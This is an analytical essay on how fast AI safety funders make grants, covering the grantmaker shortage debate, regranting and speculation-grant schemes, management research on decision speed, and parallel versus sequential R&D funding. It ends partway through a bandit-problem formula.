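In spring 2026, two senior staff members at Coefficient Giving led another project to speed up grantmaking. Coefficient's best example of the result is a $10 million grant to a mathematics institute, which it approved in 12 days. The standard process would have taken at least five weeks. But the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, so the staff presumably had less to check than they would for an unknown applicant. Coefficient does not give an average approval time.

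Coefficient can decide quickly on a large grant, but it says in the same announcement that limited staff time is the main thing keeping it from having more impact. It expects to keep rejecting many proposals, even good ones, to focus on its most important bets. Shorter investigations let each grantmaker handle more grants, but Coefficient's plans are growing faster than its capacity.

Speed also depends on the kind of grant. Berger writes that creating new organizations is labor-intensive and competes with expanding existing grantees for scarce grantmaker time, though he thinks it can bring greater benefits later. A funder that creates more new organizations may therefore take longer to answer applications, even if it makes each decision faster than before.

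### Is there really a shortage of grantmakers?

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams, argued in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the field has a shortage of grantmakers. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but depend on a tiny number of people who can find and check opportunities. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million. If Coefficient hires one person fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Under the delay formula, a year's delay would halve the money's value if 24 months remained.

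Scott Alexander doubted that the money had to go unspent. He named five organizations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators already direct millions to groups like these, which suggests that Coefficient could too.

Muehlhauser did not discuss the five individually, but he gave several reasons why a good organization might still need money. It may be looking for other funders, whose money is scarcer than Coefficient's. It may have uses for more money that are worthwhile but below Coefficient's standard. Coefficient may have funded it recently and be unable to recheck every grantee's needs every few months, or the organization may be waiting for a renewal.

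The first problem is partly a consequence of concentration, because an organization that gets most of its budget from one funder has good reason to look for another. The second is a judgment about value, not a delay. More staff would help with the last two. So an unfunded opportunity is weak evidence of a staff shortage unless we know why it went unfunded.

Muehlhauser also said that new hires on his team would probably spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking rather than answering applications. This makes the two positions easier to reconcile, since temporary evaluators may be good enough for applications and renewals even if few people can design an organization the field lacks and recruit its founder. If so, Coefficient could give more of the applications and renewals to part-time reviewers. Another reader called outside reviewers the standard remedy for such bottlenecks,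 but acknowledged that truly independent AI specialists might be hard to find.

Readers also questioned Coefficient's hiring. Muehlhauser had written that it routinely hires fewer people in a round than planned. When a reader asked why it didn't offer the job to the runner-up, he replied that it sometimes does, but that it won't hire below a high standard, partly because managers' time is scarce too. Others thought this was a poor reason to leave millions unspent, and one suggested hiring more managers. According to a rejection email that an applicant later posted, the roles drew over 1,500 applications, though that doesn't establish how many applicants could have done the job well.

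Muehlhauser's own estimate of the cost makes the high standard harder to defend on short timelines. With 24 months left, a less skilled grantmaker who starts now does better than an ideal one who starts in a year, if the less skilled one is right more than half as often. This calculation leaves out the manager's time and the harm from bad grants, and either could reverse the result.

Marcus Abramovitch objected that the field may already have enough grantmakers. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and about 50 evaluated grants full-time, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If an average organization has ten people, each grantmaker covers only about three organizations, and many of their grants are renewals. Some of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants. Manifund's later count of 140 staff at the main funders, which includes some operations staff,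 would lower the ratio to 10 to one.

A Coefficient grantmaker, speaking personally, answered that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio should count everyone who could work on AI safety if funded, because much of a grantmaker's job is to bring new people into the field. The grantmaker added that renewals can also involve advice on plans and help with key hires. Abramovitch was unconvinced and replied that abundant money and few projects could equally mean that some grantmakers should leave and run projects themselves.

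A commenter named Buhl asked why Coefficient didn't investigate less thoroughly. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, answered in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already demanding less rigor than a year earlier. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm a wrong grant does. Suppose a grantmaker can make four grants a month with thorough investigations, which pick the right work 60% of the time, or five with lighter ones. If a wrong grant only wastes money, the lighter investigations do more good as long as they are right more than 48% of the time. If a wrong grant does half as much harm as a right one does good, they have to be right more than about 55% of the time.

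Aaron Scher raised the most useful objection in July. Funders always say they need more staff, he wrote, so it matters what is scarce. If strong applicants and money are both plentiful, a few grantmakers with a fairly low standard could fund most of those applicants. Scher thought the field was closer to having plenty of money and few strong applicants. In that case, more grantmakers help only if active grantmaking works, and he had seen no evidence that justified confidence in it. Muehlhauser reported strong success, including with founders from outside Coefficient's usual networks, but his post gave no success rate.

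*What's wrong with grantmaking* proposes dividing the work. An applicant now has to identify a gap, design a project and be the right person to run it, and a grantmaker has to judge all of this at once. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, instead invites proposals from people who don't expect to lead the projects themselves. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, then helps find funders and a leader. If others do this preparation, the grantmaker only has to judge whether a particular person can carry out the plan. This could shorten the main funder's queue without giving anyone else authority over its money.

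The shortage therefore looks real for active grantmaking, but its size depends partly on how Coefficient hires and how thoroughly it investigates. Coefficient employs over half of the staff Manifund counts, so its standards affect waiting times across the field.

### Does centralized authority speed up firms?

Management researchers have studied decision speed for decades, and their findings on centralization conflict. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied eight microcomputer firms with 50 to 500 employees in 1984 and 1985, when the industry's technology and competition were changing rapidly. Her team interviewed the chief executive and the rest of top management at each firm. She used the interviews to reconstruct ten major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. She timed each decision from the first deliberate step,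 such as scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act. The executives also filled out questionnaires rating each manager's influence over different kinds of decisions.

Four firms made decisions in 1.5 to 4 months. The other four needed 6 to 18 months, about five times as long on average. Eisenhardt found that the fast firms weighed more alternatives, usually three or four at the same time, while the slow ones considered two. Three of the slow firms turned to the second option only when the first had failed. One of them, which she calls Presidential, spent nine months on a single product option and another five finding a replacement when that option failed. A fast firm, Zap, negotiated with several possible partners at once and quickly made a deal with its second choice when the first withdrew.

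Centralized power did not distinguish the fast firms from the slow ones. At Alpha, an autocratic chief executive worked alone on a new product for most of a year. His managers rejected his idea, and with the annual meeting less than a month away, he chose another without consulting them. But requiring consensus was slow too. Executives at Presidential argued for a year about whether to take on an American partner, until several opponents left the firm.

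In all four fast firms, everyone gave an opinion and the group tried to agree. If it couldn't, the chief executive decided, often together with the manager responsible for that area, so the firms could consult everyone and still decide quickly. The chief executives also relied on one or two experienced advisers.

Eight firms are too few to show how common this pattern is, and Eisenhardt used the same firms both to form her conclusions and to support them. She found that the fast firms performed better but called the evidence for this tenuous. She also warned that an impulsive chief executive's snap decisions might lead to fatal errors.

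Larger studies have linked centralization to faster decisions. *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision Making* (Wally and Baum, 1994) used data from 151 firms. Decisions appeared to be faster in centralized organizations and slower in those with more formal rules and procedures. *Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (Baum and Wally, 2003) used data collected from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000. Fast decisions predicted later growth and profit, and speed helped explain the relationship between centralization and performance.

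These samples could easily reveal a moderate tendency that can't be seen among eight firms, so centralized authority probably speeds up decisions within a firm on average. But the later study took its measures from chief executives, who may not notice how long a proposal waited before it reached them, whereas Eisenhardt's team compared the accounts of everyone in top management.

Kownatzki, Walter and colleagues (2013), in *Corporate Control and the Speed of Strategic Business Unit Decision Making*, point out that most of this research covers small and medium-sized firms. They studied five international companies with several business units each. The units decided faster when headquarters set goals, rewarded results or guided the decision process, and more slowly when headquarters imposed a strategy on them. They also cite an earlier simulation in which centralization slowed decisions in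 fast-changing but simple environments, but was more beneficial in fast-changing and complex ones, where firms have to search widely as well as act quickly.

### How far do firms resemble funders?

The business units are the closest parallel to AI safety funding, because a dominant funder can influence its grantees much as headquarters influences a unit. By that comparison, Coefficient should set goals and let the people doing the work choose the methods. In his letter, Berger warns of the opposite, a funder who thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors.

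The findings on size and formal procedures probably apply to funders too. Kownatzki and colleagues note that both surveys found that larger firms decide more slowly. Coefficient planned to hire about 70 people across all its causes in 2026, and Berger lists excessive bureaucracy among the dangers of growth. Coefficient needs more staff to shorten the queue, but a larger staff could eventually slow each decision.

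The executives in Eisenhardt's study, however, rarely faced a major strategic choice, so their speed depended on how quickly they could settle each one. Coefficient's technical safety team made over 200 grants in a year. At that volume, a decisive chief executive helps little if proposals are still waiting for an investigator.

Firms also get feedback sooner than safety funders do. A computer maker that launches the wrong product sees its sales fall within months, and Eisenhardt suggested that firms learn more when they decide more often. A safety funder may not find out before transformative AI arrives whether a research program reduced the risk. The link between speed and profit in firms is therefore poor evidence that faster funders choose better.

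Above all, a firm has to choose one course. Executives at Presidential could not each choose a different partner for the same product, so those who disagreed had to persuade the others, overrule them or wait for them to leave. Independent funders can avoid that delay because they do not need a consensus.

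## Can many independent funders act as quickly?

For small grants, independent funders are already faster than Coefficient Giving, whose best-known fast approval took 12 days. The training organization BlueDot Impact gives up to $20,000 for living costs, computing power, travel or events. According to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, applying takes about 15 minutes and decisions take about five days. The program has awarded $4.3 million in 1,362 grants, or about $3,200 each. BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes the same target speed, so the more than 80-fold increase in the total awarded since then doesn't seem to have slowed the program.

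Larger grants take longer. BlueDot's *Grants* gives a decision time of about four weeks for grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to start a new project or organization, and BlueDot had made only 19 such grants. Independent funders that can decide on millions of dollars within days are much harder to find.

### One person with a budget

In Manifund's regranting program, people who work in AI safety each approve grants alone, without a committee, and Manifund's staff handle the payments. The money can reach a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. Manifund encourages grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and regrantors' budgets have ranged from $50,000 to $400,000. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*.

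The program also tests the premise that only a few funders have enough context to choose well. In 2023, four regrantors gave $143,200 to the team that became Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had mentored the team's leader, Jesse Hoogland, so he already knew things about Hoogland's work that a large foundation would have had to find out. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* quotes Hoogland as saying that the money let the team start months earlier, and that the public endorsement probably helped the team raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Private information about researchers is spread across the people who work with them, and regranting uses some of it without a central office having to collect it first.

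Manifund claims more for this grant than the evidence supports. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the alignment organization that received $160 million from Coefficient, and Manifund calculates that its stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting since 2023. But the $7.6 million figure measures how much a later funder paid, not how much the research reduced risk, and Manifund chose the example because it turned out well. Richardson, who works at Manifund, thinks the team would probably have found other money. By his account, the regrantors saved the team several months, which is the benefit a fast funder should provide.

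### A slow round with a fast entrance

The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs a slow process and a fast one side by side. The slow one is the S-process, short for "simulation process". Evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how much good each successive dollar would do for each application. The donor makes similar estimates of how far to trust each recommender. Software then simulates different ways of dividing the money, and everyone can revise their numbers after discussion.

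The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its grant rounds take six to eight months. Applications for the 2026 main round closed on April 22, and the fund planned to announce its recommendations in September and pay by the end of the year. An applicant who met the deadline could wait five months for an answer and eight months for the money.

Speculation grants are for projects that can't wait that long. Any of the roughly 40 Speculators can approve a grant alone, in principle within a week of the request, though they have no deadline. Most organizations receive the money within a month of approval. The applicant still submits a full application, and whether the grant was a good one is judged in the next round.

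That judgment changes the Speculator's budget. In an example from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, a Speculator called Alice has $200,000 and spends $50,000 of it on one organization. The recommenders later decide that the grant did as much good as $33,000 of the best-spent money in the round. If the donor, Jaan Tallinn, chooses to replenish budgets at three times that value, Alice gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 for the next round. The organization keeps its $50,000 whatever happens. If the round's final recommendation for it is $120,000, it receives another $70,000.

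This lets one person act quickly and still be accountable to others afterwards. But Alice's budget grows fastest if she predicts what the recommenders will like, so the system rewards her less for backing something only she understands.

*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $34.92 million in connection with its 2025 round, and had already paid about a fifth of that, $6.74 million, through speculation grants, its fast route. Recipients could collect another $9.7 million only by raising matching donations from other people, which also takes time. The recommenders thought that about $590,000 of the money already paid, or 9%, was more than recipients should have received. That is a small error for such quick decisions, although several people were both Speculators and recommenders. The fund excludes a recommender's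 own estimates when it judges that person's speculation grants.

In practice, applicants usually need a fast speculation grant to reach the slower full evaluation. More than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had first received a speculation grant. An applicant needs only one enthusiastic Speculator, but one who finds none will probably never get a full evaluation.

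### Four rounds a year

Lightcone Commons keeps the S-process but plans to run it every three months. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with applications due on August 22 and recommendations two months later. Someone who applied on August 23 would get an answer in January. If applications arrive evenly through the year, the average wait is three and a half months, and payment takes up to another month. With 24 months left, a delay of four and a half months reduces a grant's value by about 19% under the delay formula, so quarterly rounds are still slow.

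Lightcone Commons spares funders from negotiating over who pays. Each funder ranks the projects or evaluators it wants to support, and none can block another's grants. Where their choices overlap, the software splits the cost in proportion to the funders' budgets. Suppose one funder with $10 million would give a project up to $100,000, and another with $5 million would give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the last $50,000 alone, so the first gives $66,667 and the second gives $83,333.

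Funders may still have to wait at the end of the round. If one funder changes its allocation, all the others may respond, and the round closes only when every funder has approved its own final list. If this went on too long, Habryka would broker a compromise or remove a funder. Once the round closes, each funder has two months to pay, and Lightcone Commons permanently bars any funder that misses that deadline.

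A funder can give chosen people budgets for immediate grants to urgent projects, and the next round reimburses them for any project it also funds. Habryka planned few of these grants for the first round, but he eventually wants most successful applicants to receive at least some money within one or two weeks. The quarterly round would then mainly reimburse grants already made.

### Small teams, single donors and prizes

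The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors, but one person, JueYan Zhang, runs it. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* describes a fund designed to act quickly, which has raised over $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants. If it gives the $40 million that Manifund expects this year, it will give about three times as much per staff member as Coefficient. Zhang can make grants without anyone else's approval, so no one is required to check his decisions for mistakes.

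Individual donors can be faster still. The AI researcher Leo Gao asked Manifund for help with the logistics of a small grants program and launched it the same day. He soon made ten grants of $10,000. Manifund now wants other employees of AI companies to pay for part of their own regranting budgets. Many of these employees already had good judgment about projects and now have spare money too.

But a donor without staff soon runs out of time. Scott Alexander, who runs a grant program through his blog, reported in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) that he had received 654 applications and funded 42. He turned down some good ideas because he couldn't evaluate them well enough to feel comfortable supporting them.

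A funder who offers a prize doesn't have to predict who will succeed. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, planned to award $40,000 in September 2026 and at least $60,000 in December for completed work, according to Granted AI. An advance commitment is similar, except that the funder specifies the result beforehand and promises to buy it. In both cases, researchers can start without waiting for a decision if they can cover their own costs. A researcher with a one in four chance of winning $40,000 would get $10,000 on average, but most likely nothing, so prizes mainly suit people who have a salary and some free time. Prizes also require a result that judges can assess. A new test for dangerous capabilities may qualify, but a five-year attempt to make AI systems trustworthy probably doesn't.

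### Did speed matter in Fast Grants?

The best-known precedent is Fast Grants, a private fund for COVID-19 research that promised decisions within 48 hours when it opened in 2020. Its organizers later surveyed the scientists it had paid. *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (Collison, Cowen and Hsu, 2021) reports that 64% of respondents said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. The organizers had hoped to speed up research and were surprised by how many respondents said their work would not have happened otherwise.

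Those answers describe what the scientists would have done without the money, which nobody observed. People tend to be generous about a funder that has just helped them and may help them again. The survey also left out the applicants Fast Grants rejected. A better test would follow those who narrowly missed out. If 40% of them did the work anyway, the claim that 64% of the funded projects depended on the grant would look about right. If 70% did, the 64% figure would be about double what it should be. Even accurate answers wouldn't show whether the projects helped against the pandemic.

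Some evidence doesn't rest on the recipients' opinions. In May 2020, the press office of the University of California, Berkeley, reported that the National Institutes of Health had granted none of the many proposals Berkeley researchers had sent it since the pandemic began. Yale researchers who developed a successful saliva test couldn't get timely money from their own school of public health, although Yale had an endowment of over $30 billion. Fast Grants was valuable because the usual funders were so slow. A new AI safety fund would save more time on projects waiting in Coefficient's queue than on those Coefficient can approve in two weeks.

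### Is a small panel decentralized?

Fast Grants made its own decisions centrally, with one organizing team and a small group choosing what to fund. But it made American research funding as a whole less centralized, because scientists whom the government had turned down or kept waiting could go to it instead. For an applicant, the important measure is how many people can independently approve a grant.

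By that standard, the speculation program is quite decentralized even though Tallinn pays for it. The S-process is too, more than its single list of results suggests. In 2025, six recommenders in the main track gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $46,000, while three in a track about preserving freedom gave it $1,561,000. The main track gave SecureBio, which works on biosecurity, $754,000, and the freedom track gave it nothing. The fund also created an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's estimates. This recommender gave neither organization anything, perhaps partly because the others had already met their needs. Still, a committee that had to compromise would probably have made quite different decisions about both organizations.

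The number of funders nonetheless overstates the number of independent judgments, because some people have roles at several funders. Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang* notes that Zhang is a Speculator and also runs his own fund. Habryka helped design the speculation program, serves as a Speculator and now runs Lightcone Commons. Five of the nine recommenders whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund named in 2025 are also on its public list of Speculators. Manifund mostly avoids choosing people who already make grants, but its 2025 regrantors included one from Longview. An applicant who fails to convince these people has fewer alternatives than a list of funders suggests.

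### Independent funders have queues too

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund was the main source of small grants in the field, and it was often late. Between January 2022 and April 2023, it evaluated over 1,000 applications with mostly part-time staff and recommended about $13 million in grants, with a median response time of 29 days. Later in 2023, the median was still about a month, but the average was about two months, so some applicants must have waited far longer. The fund still promised an answer within eight weeks on its website. One critic complained that after a missed deadline, applicants sometimes had to send several emails to get an update.

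The managers admitted this was bad and blamed a roughly fivefold increase in applications. They were also short of money, so they held on to promising applications while they waited for donations or looked for another funder. A central funder with billions of dollars rarely has that problem. But the fund's head doubted that Open Philanthropy was generally faster, and had heard similar complaints about the other large funders.

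EA Funds closed the fund in 2026, after it had granted just under $35 million over nine years, and replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a full-time team and started with about $1 million. It lists quick answers among its top priorities but declined to promise a response time until it could meet one.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also had trouble with volume. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz describes its latest round, his fourth as a recommender. Over 200 applications had passed the first filter, and the fund expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz says he always spends more than that, sometimes several times more, and he still thought the process was clearly breaking down. He remains in favor of it but prefers Lightcone Commons' rule, which lets evaluators ignore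 applications outside their expertise.

Funders that pool their money may be slower than any of them would be alone. Ten foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025 with a commitment of $500 million over five years. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the group announced its first $18.1 million seven months later, $10 million of which was for an open call that had not yet begun. The OpenAI Foundation, acting alone, opened a call in September 2025 and awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organizations in December, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Neither program is mainly about AI safety, and two cases can't settle the matter, but they fit the point that independent funders are fast only if they act separately.

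### What it costs to ask everyone

More funders also mean more applications to write. A Coefficient investigation takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Five similar investigations would take a founder 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work, and would take 100 founders about five years in total. In the Fast Grants survey, 57% of the scientists said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications.

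In return, the founder gets more chances. If five funders judge independently and each has a 20% chance of saying yes, the chance that at least one does is 67%. Independent judgment also makes it more likely that someone funds a harmful project. If the other four funders follow the first one's judgment, the founder's chance stays at 20% and the four extra applications waste time.

The funders also repeat each other's work. Before Lightcone Commons, Habryka's team ran Lightspeed Grants, which distributed about $10 million in one round. The round took roughly eight months of staff time, and five evaluators received $20,000 each. If thirty funders each built such a process, they would need about 20 years of staff time to distribute $300 million.

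Funders can spare applicants some of this work by sharing applications. Lightcone Commons imports proposals from Manifund and other funders, so the same proposal can reach several of them. Britain's AI Security Institute has gone further with its Alignment Project, in which governments, companies and funds, including Zhang's, have pooled £27 million. The institute received more than 800 applications, asked only 101 applicants for a full proposal and announced 60 grantees. Applicants had to apply only once, but this also gave them only one chance at the pooled money.

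Funders can also save effort by copying each other. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes with approval how two of the regrantors who backed Timaeus added their money because Hubinger already had. This was reasonable, since Hubinger knew the team, but when funders copy each other, four backers can provide little more information than one. If three people judge separately and are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, but only 70% if two of them copy the third.

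Copying can also give a project more money than it needs. In 2024 the researcher Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update his survey of AI safety research. Two regrantors quickly gave him $9,000, which covered the basic version. Other donors then added $12,000 and Open Philanthropy $5,000, for a total of $26,000. Leech published the survey and put the surplus toward the next year's edition, but he did not publish the polished report for policymakers that the larger budget was meant to cover. The sums were small, and a platform that shows each funder what the others have pledged should prevent most such cases.

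### Early donors and layers of funders

In May 2026, a writer who works on AI safety communications and policy urged individual donors to give early, directly and under their own names. The writer argues that large funders will have plenty to spend when an expected wave of money arrives from people who own shares in AI companies, but that they will mostly expand existing organizations. By this argument, whoever pays for an organization's first year influences where the later millions go. The writer also estimates that good projects often wait three to six months for a decision from existing funders.

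Small donors can also pay for things that large ones can't or won't. Organizations that evaluate AI companies' models need money from people with no stake in those companies. Lobbying needs donors who will give up a tax deduction, and American law caps what each person can give to a candidate. The writer warns donors against giving their money to an adviser who pools it, because all of it then follows one average view.

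The writer is confident that donors should give early but less confident about how much difference it makes. The writer gives no evidence for the claim that early donors can have orders of magnitude more impact than large grantmakers. Donors who give directly also have to find projects and judge which are good, and the people with the most money to give are often too busy to do either.

An essay from April 2026 proposes a way to involve many donors without each having to become an expert. It rejects both a single giant fund and a field in which all donors decide for themselves. Quick small grants would pay for pilots and unusual ideas. Subject specialists would regrant moderate sums, and larger grants would follow in stages as an organization showed it could use more. Prizes would pay for results that are easy to specify. All funders would publish their reasons and later report what went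 wrong, so that newcomers could learn from them.

The essay also warns that a flood of money could lead funders to all back whatever already looks respectable, and that founders could spend their time on donors rather than their work. It treats urgency as a danger in itself, because people who feel pressed to spend may approve grants they would otherwise reject. But it doesn't estimate how many evaluators each layer would need, or how much money each could handle.

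### Could this work with hundreds of millions of dollars?

The existing programs give some idea of how quickly independent funders could act. Suppose these funders have to give out $300 million a year, a little under a third of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

| Way of giving | Size | Needed for $300 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's rapid grants | $3,200 per grant | About 95,000 grants |
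| Manifund's regrantors, at the 2025 rate | $154,000 per person a year | 1,950 regrantors |
| Speculators who spend $500,000 a year | $500,000 per person a year | 600 Speculators |
| Lightcone Commons rounds | $20 million per round | 15 rounds |
| S-process rounds like that of 2025 | $34 million per round | 9 rounds |
| Funds like the Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million per fund a year | 8 funds |

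Regranting at its present size can't do this alone. It would need more than 1,400 regrantors, and 1,400 is Marcus Abramovitch's estimate of how many people work on AI safety. Manifund would like each regrantor to spend at least five hours a month on grants, which adds up to about 60 full-time jobs. Manifund argues, plausibly, that giving successful regrantors bigger budgets is easier than expanding a foundation, but its own target for 2026 is only $5 million. Eight more funds like Zhang's look much more feasible, if the field can find eight more people whom donors would trust with $40 million a year.

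Layers help more with the first step than with the total. Suppose $15 million of the $300 million goes into small grants, and 90 regrantors get $500,000 each. That leaves $240 million for larger grants. If these average just under $800,000, as Coefficient's technical safety grants did in 2025, funders have to investigate about 300 of them. Ten funders could investigate 30 each, but if they don't share their work and every applicant approaches all ten, they will carry out 3,000 investigations.

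In one sense, funding from many sources already exists on this scale, since Manifund expects funders other than Coefficient to give about $850 million this year. Most of that will come from foundations and advisers with their own staff and procedures. The budgets of the Tactical Opportunities Fund, BlueDot, Manifund and the Speculators add up to about $79 million, or 4% of the field's expected total.

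A small pool can start more projects than its size suggests if larger funders repay it. One proposal in the May argument is that large funders reimburse early donors whose projects they later support, and Lightcone Commons does this for its immediate grants. A $20 million pool can make $80 million of grants a year if it gets everything back every three months, or $37.5 million if it gets back half each time. Either way, the large funder still pays for most of the work but no longer delays its start.

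A quick first grant may give a new organization nearly all the speed it needs. In the earlier example with 24 months left, a team that needs nine months to get going has only nine months for useful work if it waits six months for a large grant. If a regrantor funds the first steps after two weeks and the large grant arrives in month six, the team is ready after 9.5 months and has 14.5 months for useful work, the same as if the large funder had decided in two weeks. But few people will leave a secure job for a project with six months of money, so the founder may not be able to hire until the large funder has at least said what the project must do to get the rest.

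## Does a short deadline call for fewer bets or more?

A quick first grant gets a team started sooner, but it achieves little if the team is doing the wrong work. Funders with many years left can recover from that mistake. Suppose a new team needs nine months before it can do useful work, and its funder can tell after 18 months whether the approach works. If the first choice fails, a funder with 60 months left can switch to a second team, which is ready in month 27 and has 33 months for useful work. A correct first choice would have given 51 months, so the mistake loses about a third of the useful time.

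With 24 months left, a funder that backs the right team first gets 15 months of useful work. If it chooses wrong, it gets none, because the second team would not be ready until three months after the deadline. Funding both teams from the start secures the 15 months as long as one of the approaches works, but the funder also has to pay for the other team.

This is the main reason to think a short deadline calls for parallel bets, meaning several approaches funded at the same time. But a short deadline also makes experiments less valuable, and there may not be enough money and people for several approaches.

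### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Economists first worked on this question for American weapons programs. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for RAND, Nelson (1959) thought the Air Force had the clearest case for parallel development when it wanted a large technical advance, it was very unsure which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. In 1961 he published a numerical example, which Scherer (2011) retells and criticizes in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

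In the example, the Air Force wants a new fighter and doesn't know which design to choose. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and testing it shows whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force develops one good design if it finds any, and otherwise develops a poor one.

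With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million, and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes in parallel, the chance that at least one design is good rises to 64%. The expected time falls to 50.8 months. The expected cost also falls, to $88 million, because the higher chance of a good design saves more in expected development costs than the second prototype adds.

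A third prototype saves more time but raises the cost, so Nelson put a price on delay. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best.

Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the option of trying designs in series. The Air Force could build one prototype, drop it if the design is poor, and build another. If it builds up to three prototypes this way and develops the third design whatever the test shows, the expected cost is $80.4 million, less than for any number of parallel prototypes, but the expected time is 65.7 months.

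| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected months | Cost including $1M per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0M | 58.0 | $148.0M |
| Two in parallel | $88.0M | 50.8 | $138.8M |
| Three in parallel | $90.8M | 46.5 | $137.3M |
| Four in parallel | $96.5M | 43.9 | $140.4M |
| Up to three in series | $80.4M | 65.7 | $146.1M |

On these figures, building three prototypes in parallel is better than building them one after another only if a month's delay costs more than about $540,000.

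### What a deadline does to the example

The following percentages are a further calculation from Nelson's numbers, since neither economist gave the Air Force a deadline. Suppose the fighter is useless unless it is ready within 40 months. A good design takes exactly 40 months and a poor one takes 70, so the Air Force succeeds only if at least one of its first prototypes has a good design. The chance of that is 40% with one prototype and 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% with three in parallel.

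With three prototypes in series, it is still 40%. If the first design is poor, the Air Force learns this in month 20. It finishes testing the second in month 40 and would then need another 20 months to develop that design. The cheapest strategy in the table is now no better than building a single prototype.

The deadline matters in this way only within a certain range. With 60 months, there is time for a second attempt, which raises the chance of success from trying prototypes one after another to 64%. With 70 months or more, a single prototype is enough, because even a poor design will be ready if the Air Force keeps developing it. With 39 months, every strategy fails, so a funder has to ask how long each approach takes before asking how many to fund.

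The 78.4% also depends on the three designs succeeding or failing independently. If they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, the second and third prototypes don't raise the chance of success.

### Waiting to see what works

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, analyzed a more general case, which is closer to research than to building aircraft. There are many possible approaches, each takes one period, and only one needs to succeed. If ten approaches each have a 20% chance, running them all at once gives an 89% chance of success after one period. Running them one at a time takes ten periods to reach 89%, and gives a 36% chance if the deadline comes after two.

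A funder with time for two rounds can fund five approaches in the first round and the other five only if the first five all fail. The chance of success by the end is still 89%, but the funder pays for 6.6 approaches on average instead of ten.

Spreading the funding over more rounds saves more money. Scherer calculated the cheapest way to try up to 60 approaches over six periods when each has a 5% chance of success, which gives a 95% chance that at least one works. The funder tries 6 approaches in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one works. On average, it pays for about 23. A funder with only one period must pay for all 60 to get the same chance, which costs about 2.6 times as much.

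Series funding also lets researchers learn from each failure. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* describes the same tradeoff in product design. It treats parallel tests as faster, but finds that designers need more of them because they can't use the results of one test to plan the next. Suppose that, in Nelson's example, studying a poor first design raises the second design's chance of being good from 40% to 60%. Two attempts in series then succeed 76% of the time, compared with 64% for two in parallel. A funder with 60 months should probably wait for that lesson, but one with 40 months can't use it.

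Scherer concluded that running every attempt at once is not always best, although people often said it was, "especially in military circles". The best schedule depends on how much a success is worth in each period after it arrives. In his 2011 calculations, where benefits could continue until year 25, spreading the attempts over two periods was substantially more profitable than running them all in the first. A third or fourth period added little.

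AI safety funders who expect short timelines may not have those 25 years. If a method has to be ready before transformative AI arrives, a success one period late could be worthless, which favors running more approaches at once. But if safety work does a steady amount of good each month until then, as the delay formula assumes, a shorter deadline also leaves fewer months in which a success can help. Scherer's rule is to add approaches as long as the next one's expected benefit exceeds its cost, so under that assumption a short deadline reduces the number worth funding.

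### Why explore if there is no time to use the answer?

Mathematicians study a related problem, called the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player chooses one slot machine each round without knowing how much each machine pays on average. Trying an unfamiliar machine gives the player information, but that information is useful only if the player has rounds left to use it.

Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyzes a version with a fixed number of rounds. Each machine gets a number called its index. This is the highest price per round that a rational player would pay to use the machine, if the player can stop at any time. Written out,

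γ = the largest price for which some stopping rule gives E[(μ − γ) × τ] ≥ 0

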